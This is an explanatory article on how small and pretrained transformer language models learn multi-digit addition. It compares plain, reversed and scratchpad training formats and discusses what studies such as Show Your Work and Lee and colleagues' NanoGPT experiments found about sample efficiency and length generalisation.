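# Teaching a language model to add with written intermediate steps: how the detail of the steps affects learning and generalisation

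## Column addition and how a language model is trained to do it

Adding long numbers is a standard small task for studying how language models learn. A language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which compute each new piece of text by combining information from the pieces before it. The two main ways to teach a transformer to add are to train it on finished sums, such as 128+367=495, or on sums that also include the written working, called a scratchpad or trace. The working shows the total of each column, the carries and the partial answer. The choice affects how many examples the model needs, how much text it has to process, and whether it can then add numbers longer than any in its training data. An option that is better in one of these respects can be worse in another.

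Researchers teach language models addition to study how the models learn, since a calculator already adds better than any of them. Addition suits this purpose because everyone agrees on the correct procedure, a short program can generate as many examples as an experiment needs, and the experimenter can check every answer digit by digit. Memorising is also easy to rule out, because ten thousand training examples cover at most one percent of the million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999.

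### The column rule

Column addition of two numbers proceeds one column at a time, from right to left. Let a and b be the two digits in a column, and let c be the carry from the column to its right. The answer digit is (a + b + c) mod 10, the last digit of the total. The new carry is 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The units column starts with c = 0, and a carry out of the leftmost column becomes an extra leading digit. The carry is always 0 or 1 because a column's total is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19.

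For 128+367 the rule runs as follows.

| Column | a | b | c | a + b + c | Answer digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 495. The rule is the same for every column and fits in a lookup table with 200 entries (ten values of a, ten of b, two of c). Anyone who can use it to add three-digit numbers can also add 300-digit numbers, though it takes longer.

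### Tokens, prediction and training

A language model works on tokens, which a program called a tokeniser produces by cutting up the text. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a digit. The usual training task is next-token prediction, in which the network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write an answer, the trained network outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again on the result. It cannot change a digit it has already written, so it must do all the calculation for each digit in the run that outputs it, unless the text already contains some of the intermediate results.

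Digit-by-digit tokenisation makes each digit a separate token, so the question 347+231= becomes eight tokens and the answer 578 becomes three. Other tokenisers give each number up to 999 a single token, so the same question becomes four tokens and the answer one. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen and the early Llama models as splitting numbers into single digits, and the newer Llama and open GPT models as using tokens of up to three digits.

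A model that writes a three-digit answer as one token makes a single choice among a thousand, and training gives no partial credit for getting two of the three digits right. A model that writes each digit as its own token makes three choices among ten, and training corrects each one separately. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers on three-digit addition both ways. The best digit-by-digit models got every test sum right, while the best whole-number models averaged 85%. They also trained two mixed versions, with digits on one side of the equals sign and whole numbers on the other. Models with the same kind of output had similar training curves, so they argue that the output format makes the difference. But the best models of both mixed types averaged close to 99%, so among the best models, only those that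 used whole numbers on both sides did much worse.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of writing out the training sums. It avoided the issue by making every character a token.

A transformer's position encoding marks where each token is in the sequence. Lee and colleagues used the absolute form, in which every place in the sequence has its own marker. This is awkward for addition because the network has to learn from examples which places hold digits of the same column. In 128+367=, the units digits are at places 3 and 7, the tens digits at 2 and 6, and the hundreds digits at 1 and 5. If the first number were 28, every digit of the second would move one place to the left. Some researchers have since changed the position encoding so that it lines up the digits of a column directly.

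Training from scratch starts from random weights. Lee and colleagues did this with NanoGPT, a small transformer with about 10.6 million weights, so its ability with numbers came entirely from the sums they gave it. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has learned from other data, usually a large body of ordinary text. Such a model has already processed many numbers, nearly all in the usual left-to-right order.

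### Why the order of the answer matters

The plain format writes a sum as ordinary text does, with the top digit of the answer first, as in 128+367=495. A model trained on this format therefore has to output the 4 before the 9 and the 5. The reverse format keeps the question the same but writes the answer from the units digit upward, as in 128+367=594.

Lee and colleagues prove a lemma that some algorithm can output the digits of the sum from lowest to highest, using at each position only the two digits there and the carry from the position before. Column addition is such an algorithm, so the proof is short. The reverse format does not write the carry down, but it can be worked out from the previous column. That column produced a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two digits. In 128+367, the units digit of the answer, 5, is smaller than 8 + 7, so there was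 a carry. The tens digit, 9, is not smaller than 2 + 6, so there was none. However long the numbers are, each answer digit can therefore be worked out from at most five digits, which are the current column's two, the previous column's two, and the answer digit just written.

When an answer is written from left to right, its first digit can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1000. Adding one to a single units digit changes every digit of the answer. In the second sum, the units give 5 + 5 = 10 and carry 1 to the tens, which give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 and carry 1 to the hundreds, which also give 10. A model that writes the leftmost digit first has to work out all of these carries before it outputs anything.

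By Lee and colleagues' other lemma, an algorithm that outputs the digits from highest to lowest must have access to all the digits of both numbers from its first output onward. Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024) prove this by contradiction in the conference version of the paper. Suppose an algorithm could skip one digit of the first number. Let the second number be all nines and the first all zeros, except that the skipped digit may be 0 or 1. With three digits and the tens digit skipped, 000+999 gives 0999 and 010+999 gives 1009. The leading digit of the answer depends on the skipped digit, so the algorithm must get one of the two sums wrong. The same argument works for any digit, so none can be skipped. The paper therefore calls top-first addition a "global" function and units-first addition a "local" one, and it attributes the plain format's poor results to the greater difficulty of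 learning the global function.

The lemma describes the worst case, which is rare for random digits. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 8 or less and never produce a carry, even if they receive one. Another 45 sum to 10 or more and always produce one, which is the .45 chance of a carry that *On adding a list of numbers (and other one-dependent determinantal processes)* (2009) gives for decimal digits. The other ten pairs, which sum to exactly 9, produce a carry only if they receive one. With random digits, the next lower column therefore leaves the carry undecided with probability 1/10, and the next k columns all do so with probability 10^-k, provided the numbers have more than k lower columns. An adder that starts from the top and inspects lower columns one by one until the carry is certain needs to look at only about 1.1 of them on average (1 + 1/10 + 1/100 and so on).

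A model can get most carries right with a shortcut. An adder that works out each carry from only the next column to the right, and guesses with even odds when that column sums to 9, gets the carry wrong about 5% of the time. Looking two columns to the right cuts the error to about 0.5%. Such an adder gets most random training sums right, so training rarely corrects it, and a random test set of short numbers will mostly miss the flaw. Long numbers expose it more, because more of their digits depend on uncertain carries. In a ten-digit sum, nine of the answer digits depend on a carry that one column may not settle, so the one-column adder makes roughly 0.45 wrong carries per sum.

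Large pretrained models seem to do something close to this. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested three open models with seven or eight billion weights each. In one of their examples, 147+255, the tens digits sum to 9 and the units produce a carry, so looking one column ahead cannot determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. They sorted three-digit additions into five sets of 100 by carry pattern. Gemma and Mistral, which write one digit at a time, did well on the first digit when the tens digits did not sum to 9 and badly when they did. Llama-3, which writes three digits at a time, showed the same weakness at the boundary between two tokens.

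Their estimate of the shortcut's accuracy is less convincing. They put it at 97.4% for the first digit, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and not far from Mistral's 94.6%. But the estimate treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, and 9 is the most common. For random digits, the shortcut should be right 95% of the time. With one solved example in the prompt, Gemma reached 98.0% and Mistral 97.5%, so both probably make some use of the units column too. The results on the five sorted sets do not depend on this estimate and are better evidence.

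The same dependence shows up inside small models trained from scratch. In their 2026 tokenisation study, Baeumel and colleagues fitted probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer digit from the network's internal activity, just before the model wrote its first answer digit. When the model wrote units first, the probes recovered the tens digit 11% of the time, which is about chance. When it wrote the top digit first, they recovered the second answer digit 29% of the time, and 69% in a version that took in whole numbers and wrote out single digits. Training at that position rewards only the next digit, so the model most likely works on later digits early because it needs the carry to get the first digit right.

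Transformers can also learn to follow longer chains of carries. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines sums such as 555555555+444444448, where the carry from the units must pass through eight columns that each sum to 9. The trained network computes each column's own carry early and resolves the chain only when it reads out the answer. Transformers can therefore learn to add with the top digit first, and the argument for writing the units first is that it should be easier to learn.

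Experiments on other step-by-step calculations support that case. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, trained transformers to write sequences in which each entry depends on the previous entry and one new input, much as each carry does. In one task, the next entry is the previous entry plus the new input, or zero if that total is negative. Models got 99.6% of 20-entry sequences entirely right when they wrote the entries in order, and 5.6% when they wrote them backwards. The researchers also built an automatic search that favours the order that reduces training error fastest in a short trial. For multiplication, it found the units-first order.

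Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found a counterexample in addition itself. In *Shattered Compositionality*, they trained a network of the same size as Lee and colleagues' on a million sums of four numbers, each below 1,000. The plain format reached low error sooner than the reverse format. In both formats the model learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, the opposite of the order in which the column rule works. The researchers attribute this to correlations in the data. A large hundreds digit in any of the four numbers makes a large total more likely, so that digit alone helps predict the thousands digit of the answer. Predicting the units digit better than chance requires all four input units digits. When they switched off the training signal for the thousands digit in the reverse format, the error on the three lower digits stayed at about 90%, the same as guessing,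 even though the units digit depends on only four input digits.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues varied the number of training examples and measured the resulting accuracy, while Zhao and colleagues used a fixed set of one million examples and counted training steps. Zhao and colleagues also used sums of four numbers, where a carry can be as large as 3. Still, their result limits what the lemmas can explain. The lemmas show which digits an algorithm needs, but a model can be slow to learn even a function that needs few inputs.

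### Examples, tokens and length

Comparisons between formats use three measures. Sample efficiency is how few training examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy, usually measured as the share of test sums with every answer digit right. Token efficiency is how few tokens the model needs to reach that accuracy, counted either in the training text or in its output when it is used. Length generalisation is how accurately the model adds numbers with more digits than any in the training data.

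A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a trace makes each example ten times as long and cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter. Sample efficiency improves fourfold, but the training text becomes two and a half times as long, and the model has to write the long trace for every sum it answers after training. Whether the trace is worth using depends on whether examples or computation is scarcer. A short program can generate addition examples with almost no effort, so the number of tokens matters more for addition than for subjects where people have to write each worked solution.

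Generalisation to longer sums is separate from both. A model may reach perfect accuracy on three-digit sums from very few examples and still fail on four digits, because it can fit the three-digit sums without learning a column rule that works at other lengths. Its calculation may depend on particular positions in the sequence, and with absolute position encoding a longer sum extends to positions whose markers training never adjusted. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the format that needed the fewest examples used more training tokens than the reverse format did, and no format gave correct answers beyond the trained number of digits.

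## The first scratchpad for long addition (2021)

Some neural networks could add numbers far longer than those in their training sums years before researchers tried written steps on language models. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, achieved this by training a network on execution traces, which are complete records of the operations a correct program carries out. The network was recurrent, meaning that it processed a sequence one step at a time and kept a memory between steps. For addition, it used a grid with four rows for the two numbers, the carries and the answer, and a movable pointer marked one place in each row. At every step, the network received the digits at the four pointers and chose the next operation, such as writing a digit, moving a pointer or starting a smaller routine.

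In the trace for 96+125, the routine that adds one column writes 1 in the answer row, moves the carry pointer one place to the left, writes 1 there and moves the pointer back. Another routine then moves all four pointers one column to the left, and the cycle repeats. Reed and de Freitas trained the network on 32 examples for sums of 1 to 20 digits (their wording could mean 32 in total or 32 of each length). It added correctly at every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits.

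They also trained ordinary recurrent networks of the same size on sums without traces. A network that received the two numbers one after the other got only one or two digits reliably. Another received both numbers in reverse, one column at a time, and had to output each column's answer digit immediately. With twice as many examples as the network trained on traces, it could add numbers of just over 2,000 digits. Lining up the columns therefore accounts for much of the success, and the input can be arranged that way without any written steps.

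In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) changed the traces so that the addition program called itself after each column. Every call resets the network's memory, so its work on one column cannot depend on how many columns came before. After training on 200 traces of sums with at most three digits, both the recursive and original versions added correctly at every length tried, up to 5,000 digits. A difference appeared only when Cai and colleagues cut the training set to five one-digit sums. The recursive version could then add longer numbers made up of those same columns, such as 822+233, but the original could not.

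Recursion also made it possible to prove that the trained network correctly adds any two numbers with the same number of digits, however long they are. Each call covers only two neighbouring columns, so 20,181 sums include every situation that can arise with such numbers. The network handled all of them correctly.

Both networks had help that a language model lacks. The grid kept the columns apart, and the pointers supplied the right digits at each step. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) attributes transformers' difficulty with addition mainly to their inability to represent the exact position of each digit in a long sequence.

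### The trace for 29+57

GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits when given a few examples in its prompt. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suspected that this was partly because the model had to answer in a single pass through the network, which allows the same amount of computation however hard the sum is. They kept the ordinary transformer and changed only its training text, writing out the steps of column addition between the question and the answer. They called these written steps a scratchpad.

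Their printed example is 29+57, written as 2 9 + 5 7 so that each digit becomes a separate token. Earlier in 2021, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin had reported in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* that a model failed to learn five-digit addition when its tokens were chunks such as "32". The first four lines below are the scratchpad, which sits between an opening and a closing marker, and the fifth is the answer.

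| Text | What it records |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The question again, with a starting carry of 0 after "C:" |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | The units are done: 9 + 7 = 16, so the answer digit is 6 and the carry is 1. Only the tens digits remain before the comma |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | The tens are done: 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, which goes in front of the 6. The carry is 0 and no digits remain |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry, placed in front of the answer digits |
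| 8 6 | The final answer, without the leading zero |

Each line contains the digits still to be added, the answer so far and the carry, which is all the model needs to write the next line. To write the second line, the model has to copy the two numbers without their last digits, then work out the answer digit 6 and the new carry 1 from the 9, the 7 and the carry of 0, without writing down the total, 16. The trace records more than a simplified scratchpad, which has only the answer digit and carry for each column, and less than a detailed one, which also includes the column sums and the lengths of the numbers.

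All this copying makes the scratchpad long. For two eight-digit numbers, the scratchpad and answer take roughly 160 tokens, compared with eight or nine for the answer alone, and the length grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Nye and colleagues only used problems whose scratchpad fitted into 512 tokens, a limit this format would reach at about 15 digits.

### The experiment

Nye and colleagues started with transformers already trained on web documents and dialogue. For addition, they used models with 2 million to 1 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits, for 5,000 steps of 32 examples, so the model went through each sum 1.6 times on average. They trained a second set of models the same way, except that the examples contained only the question and the answer, most significant digit first. They tested the models on 10,000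 new sums of numbers with up to eight digits, and on 1,000 sums each at nine and ten digits.

Above a critical model size, models with a scratchpad could do sums of up to eight digits. Models that answered directly failed at every size. On nine and ten digits, the direct models failed completely, while the accuracy of the scratchpad models rose steadily with model size.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) classes the benefit of the scratchpad as an emergent ability, meaning one that smaller models lack and larger models have. It puts the critical size for eight-digit sums at about 40 million weights. Elsewhere, the paper lists the model trained with the corresponding amount of computation at 57 million weights, and the next smaller model in the family has 17 million, so the threshold could be anywhere between the two.

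The jump may look sharper than it is. If one wrong token anywhere spoils the answer and errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of tokens right completes a 160-token trace correctly 20% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right does so 85% of the time. A small, smooth gain in accuracy per token then looks like a sudden new skill. *Emergent Abilities* acknowledges that all-or-nothing scoring can have this effect but says it does not fully explain the jumps, since similar ones occur in multiple-choice tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested, citing a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that such jumps disappear under smoother measures.

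This dispute is about the shape of the curve and doesn't affect the gap between the two kinds of model. The direct models failed even though all-or-nothing scoring should, if anything, favour them, since they have only eight or nine tokens to get right.

### Why a scratchpad might help

Nye and colleagues gave three main reasons to expect the scratchpad to help. The first is that the amount of computation can adapt to the problem. The network runs eight or nine times to answer an eight-digit sum directly. With the scratchpad it runs about 160 times, and more for longer sums.

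Their second reason is that a scratchpad lets the model write intermediate results, such as carries, as tokens in the text and look them up when it needs them. Without one, the model has to hold every carry in its activations, the temporary numbers inside the network during a run.

The third is that writing a result down rounds it. Inside a network, a carry of 1 is a pattern of activations that may be slightly off, and these small errors can build up over a long calculation. Nye and colleagues give Neural Turing Machines, an earlier design that uses recurrence for long calculations, as an example of a network where this can happen. When a language model writes a token, it has to choose one symbol, and if it chooses the right one, the next step starts from an exact value. This protects only against small errors, because if the model writes a wrong digit, every later line builds on it.

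*Show Your Work* also notes that a person can read the scratchpad, find the line where a calculation went wrong and revise the format, which the researchers did during the project.

Nye and colleagues did not test any of these reasons separately. For example, they did not try a trace of meaningless filler tokens, which would have given the model extra runs without any stored results. They did test a rival explanation, that the scratchpad helps simply because each example contains more to learn from. They took models trained with the scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly, using the same procedure as for the original direct models. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit, which suggests that the model has to write the steps when it answers to benefit from them.

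The test does not rule out the extra learning signal, though. A direct answer starts with the top digit, so a model switching from the scratchpad has to learn a different calculation, and 5,000 training steps may be too few for much to carry over. The abstract of a later workshop version of *Show Your Work* gives the learning signal a larger role. It suggests that training on the written steps helps a model generalise from small calculations to larger ones, and that the final result improves because each prediction is easier.

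### One trace, one amount of data

The experiment used only one trace design, so it could not separate the effect of having steps from the effect of how much they record. The scratchpad also works out the units digit first, while the direct models had to write the top digit first, which is harder because of carries. This difference in order could explain some of the gap. Nye and colleagues did not test a direct model that wrote its answer in reverse, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the order.

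The scratchpad models also trained on much more text. Every model had 100,000 examples, but an eight-digit sum has about seven times as many tokens with its scratchpad as without it. Because the number of examples didn't vary, the results don't show how many either method needs.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the amount of training data matters. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights to predict the results of Python programs, either directly or by writing out the program's state line by line. With 374 training problems, the direct version solved 10.3% of the test problems and the scratchpad version 5.1%. The researchers then added results or traces from about 17,000 programs the model had written. The scratchpad version rose to 17.3% and the direct version fell to 5.1%. These figures do not apply to addition, because program execution is far more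 varied, but written steps can evidently do worse than bare answers when there are few examples.

Every model in the experiment had also been pretrained on ordinary text before it saw a scratchpad, so the result left open whether pretraining was necessary. Lee and colleagues showed in 2023 that it was not, by training a small model to add from scratch. Their model has 10.6 million weights, making it smaller than the 17-million-weight model that gained nothing from the scratchpad in 2021, although their main comparison used three-digit sums, which are easier. They found that larger models do learn arithmetic better, but that size is "not a necessary trait". Their four formats also varied in how much detail they included. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* examined the separate components of a scratchpad placed in GPT-3's prompt, and other researchers designed new traces for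 numbers much longer than ten digits.

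## Four formats compared on one small model (2023)

In 2023, Lee and colleagues varied both the format and the amount of training data, which Nye and colleagues had kept fixed. They trained a new copy of one small transformer for each combination of format and training-set size to find how many examples each of the four formats needs. Several figures differ in the revised version they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

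### The same sum in four formats

The plain format is 128+367=495, and the reverse format is 128+367=594 with a dollar sign at each end to mark where an example starts and stops. Both scratchpad formats put the question first, under the label "Input", and everything the model has to write after it, under the label "Target". In the simplified scratchpad, the target is one short line for each column, followed by the answer:

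```
A->5 , C->1
A->9 , C->0
A->4 , C->0.
495
```

A is the answer digit and C is the carry. The model has to produce the first line without writing the units total, 15. At the end it also has to reverse the digits, because it wrote them starting with the units and the final answer starts with the hundreds.

The detailed scratchpad writes out the 15 and keeps the partial answer in its normal order. A pair of tags encloses everything except the last line. (The original has no spaces just inside the brackets.)

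| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| `[ 1,2,8 ] has 3 digits.` | The first number, split into digits, and its length |
| `[ 3,6,7 ] has 3 digits.` | The same for the second number |
| `[ 1,2,8 ] + [ 3,6,7 ] , A=[ ] , C=0 , 8+7+0=15 , A->5 , C->1` | The digits still to add, the empty partial answer, the starting carry, the units total, and the new digit and carry |
| `[ 1,2 ] + [ 3,6 ] , A=[ 5 ] , C=1 , 2+6+1=9 , A->9 , C->0` | The same for the tens |
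| `[ 1 ] + [ 3 ] , A=[ 9,5 ] , C=0 , 1+3+0=4 , A->4 , C->0` | The same for the hundreds |
| `[ ] + [ ] , A=[ 4,9,5 ] C=0 , END` | No digits remain |
| `4 9 5` | The final answer, copied from the line above |

Every calculation in this trace is a sum of three small numbers, and the rest is copying. However, a detailed example has more than twenty times as many characters as a plain one.

### The model and its training sums

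Lee and colleagues trained a 10.6-million-weight NanoGPT from scratch, treating each character as a token. A model trained on plain sums therefore has a vocabulary of 13 tokens (the ten digits, the plus sign, the equals sign and the line break). They joined the examples into one long text and cut training passages from it at random starting points. They trained the model to predict every character, including those in the question.

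Each model answered 10,000 random test sums that were not in its training set. It sampled each character from its predicted probabilities, with some extra weight on the more likely characters. A model can therefore score 100% only if it is almost certain of every character.

Training sums drawn at random would include very few short ones. Only 100 of the million pairs of numbers below 1,000 consist of two one-digit numbers, so a random set of 10,000 sums would contain about one such pair and about 100 others in which both numbers are below 100. About 70% of random sums have one or two carries, and the rest have none or three.

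Lee and colleagues therefore balanced the training data by number length and by number of carries. Their set of 10,000 sums contains all 100 one-digit sums, 900 sums in which the longer number has two digits, and 9,000 in which it has three. The same 10,000 sums include 2,500 for each number of carries from zero to three. The smaller sets also contain all 100 one-digit sums, with the other groups reduced roughly in proportion.

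With numbers padded with zeros to a fixed length, balancing the carries raised accuracy on sums with three carries from 95.0% to 98.2%, and on two-digit sums from 96.2% to 99.7%. Overall accuracy rose only from 97.7% to 98.3%, because most random test sums are of the common kinds.

### How many examples each format needs

For sums of numbers with up to three digits, each more detailed format reached 100% with fewer examples than the one before it.

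| Format | Training examples needed for 100% |
|---|---|
| Plain | Not reached with 10,000 |
| Reverse | More than 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 |

These figures are coarse because the only training sets below 10,000 examples had 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. So the detailed scratchpad probably needs between 500 and 1,000 examples, and the simplified one between 1,000 and 2,000.

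The figure for the reverse format is the least certain. In the first version of their paper, Lee and colleagues wrote that the reverse model learns addition perfectly at around 2,500 examples, but also that it needs more than double the simplified scratchpad's 2,000. The conference version omits the 2,500, keeps the comparison, and describes a jump from no ability to perfect addition between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. These statements are consistent if accuracy gets close to 100% at about 2,500 examples and the last few errors take longer to disappear. Even with 10,000 examples, the reverse model averaged 99.87%. The simplified scratchpad's advantage over reverse may therefore be smaller for anyone who can accept an occasional wrong answer.

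Results for the plain format vary too. In the first version, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, and one table gave 87.18% with 10,000 examples. The conference version has 88.17% in one table and an average of 92.65% in another, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Plain-format models did not reach 100% in either version.

The scratchpad models trained for 50,000 training steps, and the plain and reverse models for 5,000. Each training step processed fewer tokens for the scratchpad models, so their total was only about two and a half times as large. This difference probably doesn't explain why the plain format stalled, because the plain model still went through its 10,000 examples about 2,500 times.

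### Why the plain model stalls

Lee and colleagues attribute the plain format's poor results to the most significant digit coming first, but their breakdown by number length suggests that something else causes most of the errors. The plain model's accuracy was as follows.

| | Second number has 1 digit | Second number has 2 digits | Second number has 3 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number has 1 digit | 72.8% | 42.2% | 77.0% |
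| First number has 2 digits | 27.8% | 60.0% | 91.4% |
| First number has 3 digits | 38.6% | 61.2% | 97.0% |

About 81% of random test sums add two three-digit numbers, and the plain model gets 97% of those right. Weighting its accuracy on each combination of lengths by how often that combination occurs gives an overall accuracy of 92.5%, almost exactly the average in the conference version. About two thirds of the errors come from the remaining 19% of sums, which have at least one shorter number. Long carries are no more common in those sums, so the difficulty of the top digit cannot be the main cause. The reverse model gets at least 94% right for every combination of lengths.

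The plain model's answers also depended on which number came first. It got 91.4% of sums right when a two-digit number came before a three-digit one, and 61.2% when the three-digit number came first. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave a plain model 9,900 pairs of numbers in both orders. It got both right for 8,700 pairs, both wrong for 164, and only one right for the other 1,036. Column addition gives the same answer in either order, so the model was not doing column addition. The researchers suspect that some combinations of short numbers were too rare in the training data, despite the balancing.

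Small changes to the layout removed most of the plain format's errors. With 10,000 plain examples, padding every number with zeros raised accuracy from 88.17% to 97.74%, and putting dollar signs around each example raised it to 97.76%. The main comparison used dollar signs in the reverse format but not in the plain one, because the researchers wanted the plain format to represent ordinary data, so some of the gap between the two comes from the dollar signs. When both formats had them, the plain model was still less accurate than the reverse model and needed more examples.

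Putting solved sums before the question also helped a model trained only on plain sums. Lee and colleagues found that sums with wrong answers helped almost as much as correct ones, so the benefit probably came from seeing the layout rather than from learning anything about addition.

### The jump from failure to success

The reverse model gets almost nothing right when trained on 1,000 examples and almost everything right when trained on 4,000. Lee and colleagues explain this partly by comparing learning to add with matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table when only some of its entries are known.

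The sums of two numbers form such a table, in which each entry is its row number plus its column number. Any three corners of a rectangle in the table determine the fourth. For example, 12+30=42, 12+45=57 and 50+30=80 imply that 50+45 = 57 + 80 − 42 = 95. An algorithm that repeatedly fills in missing corners almost always completes the table if it starts with enough entries, but gets stuck if it starts with too few. The number of entries it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows. For a table with 100 rows, the algorithm and NanoGPT both began to succeed at about 1,500 known sums.

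This comparison covers only one table size, so the match could be a coincidence. The network can also add numbers that are missing from the training data, which the algorithm can't do because a missing number's row has no known entries. When Lee and colleagues removed 500 of the 1,000 numbers from the training sums, the reverse model got every test sum with a removed number right. The plain model got 94.4% of them right, slightly more than its overall score. Each digit is a separate token, so the digits of a missing number still appear in other numbers.

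Removing a digit from one column lowers accuracy more. When no training number had a 5 in the units place, the reverse model averaged 90.3% accuracy on sums with a 5 there, and results varied widely between runs. The first version of the experiment gave 66%. Random guessing would score far lower, so the model must have transferred some of what it learned about 5s from the other columns.

### What happens when earlier digits are wrong

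Lee and colleagues tested what rule the models had learned by giving them answers that already contained mistakes. For a three-digit sum, they supplied the first two answer digits and checked the third digit that the model wrote. In one version, they replaced both supplied digits with random wrong ones. In the other, they changed only the second digit, by one.

| Supplied digits | Reverse, exactly right | Reverse, within 1 | Plain, exactly right | Plain, within 1 |
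|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong digits | 81.26% | 100% | 49.88% | 61.55% |
| Second digit off by one | 90.47% | 100% | 99.85% | 100% |

The reverse format writes the digits of the sum from last to first, so the correct output for 128+367 is 594, and the third digit is the hundreds digit. Suppose the model receives 2 and 1 in place of the 5 and the 9. The hundreds column is 1 + 3 = 4 plus a possible carry, so a model that adds this column correctly will write 4 or 5, even if it gets the carry wrong. The reverse model was never off by more than one, which is strong evidence that it had learned the column rule for each digit.

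The 81% also suggests that the model works out the carry from both the question and the answer digit it has just written. If it used only the question, wrong answer digits would make no difference and it would always be exactly right. If it only compared the previous answer digit with the sum of the two digits above it, it would be exactly right about 70% of the time, by a rough count for random digits.

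The plain model writes the units digit third, though it should be the easiest digit because it depends on only two digits of the question. Random mistakes in the first two digits of the answer cut the model's accuracy to about half, and many of its answers were off by more than one. The model had learned to use the higher digits of the answer to work out the units digit, which column addition never does. The test is somewhat unfair to both models, because answers with random mistakes never appear in training.

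### Longer sums and one extra digit

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison for sums of up to 5, 7 and 10 digits. They included all 100 one-digit sums and divided the rest of the training set equally among the other combinations of number lengths. For ten digits there are 54 other combinations, so a set of 100,000 sums contains only 1,850 in which both numbers have ten digits. The plain format needed more examples as the numbers got longer. The reverse and scratchpad formats needed about the same number at every length, so their advantage grew.

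The researchers also took models that could already add short numbers and trained them further on longer sums. In one experiment, models trained on sums of up to three digits continued with four-digit sums only. Networks often lose an old skill when they train on a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The plain model completely lost its ability to do one-, two- and three-digit sums. The reverse and simplified scratchpad models kept some of their ability with one- and two-digit sums. The detailed scratchpad model learned the four-digit sums and kept its accuracy on the shorter ones, apart from a small, temporary dip on three-digit sums.

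However, the four models had different learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. The plain model's rate was a hundred times that of the detailed scratchpad model. Smaller changes disturb less of what a network has already learned, so the lower rate must account for some of the difference. But Lee and colleagues lowered the rates step by step until the models could no longer learn the four-digit sums, so the detailed model could evidently learn them with much smaller changes to its weights. This makes sense because a fourth digit adds one more line of a kind the model can already write.

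In the other experiment, they prevented forgetting by mixing sums of every length from 1 to k + 1 digits, and counted how many of the longest sums the model needed to learn that length. They did this for several lengths up to eight digits. Models using the reverse format or either scratchpad needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to learn one more digit, and the number stayed about the same as the sums got longer. Models using the plain format needed many more, and the number rose with each digit.

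Learning a new length from a few thousand examples takes much less training than learning addition at that length from nothing. The model is still far from knowing the rule, though, since someone who knows column addition needs no new examples. Lee and colleagues said in a talk that their models learn "pseudo" algorithms, and no format let them add numbers longer than those in training.

### Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 examples

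All the models so far started from random weights, so Lee and colleagues also tried the formats on three pretrained versions of GPT-3, from the small Ada through Curie to the large Davinci. They fine-tuned each one through OpenAI's service on 1,000 sums in one format, with four passes through the data. Before fine-tuning, none of the three got more than 2% of the test sums right.

| Model and task | Plain | Reverse | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
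|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci, addition | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Curie, addition | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Ada, addition | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Davinci, subtraction | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |
| Curie, subtraction | 24.1% | 6% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| Ada, subtraction | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 81.5% |

With the detailed scratchpad, model size made no difference to addition, and Ada scored slightly higher than Davinci. In the other three formats, only Davinci learned to add with any reliability.

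Ada did surprisingly badly with the simplified scratchpad, getting 0.6% of sums right, hardly more than with the plain format. One likely reason is that GPT-3's tokeniser can put several digits into one token. The researchers put spaces between the digits in the plain and reverse formats to keep them separate, but not in the simplified scratchpad, so the model had to extract single digits from longer tokens before it could add a column. The detailed scratchpad also starts from an unspaced question, but its first two lines split each number into digits. Writing those lines may account for a large part of its advantage with GPT-3. NanoGPT takes single characters as input, so it would not need them.

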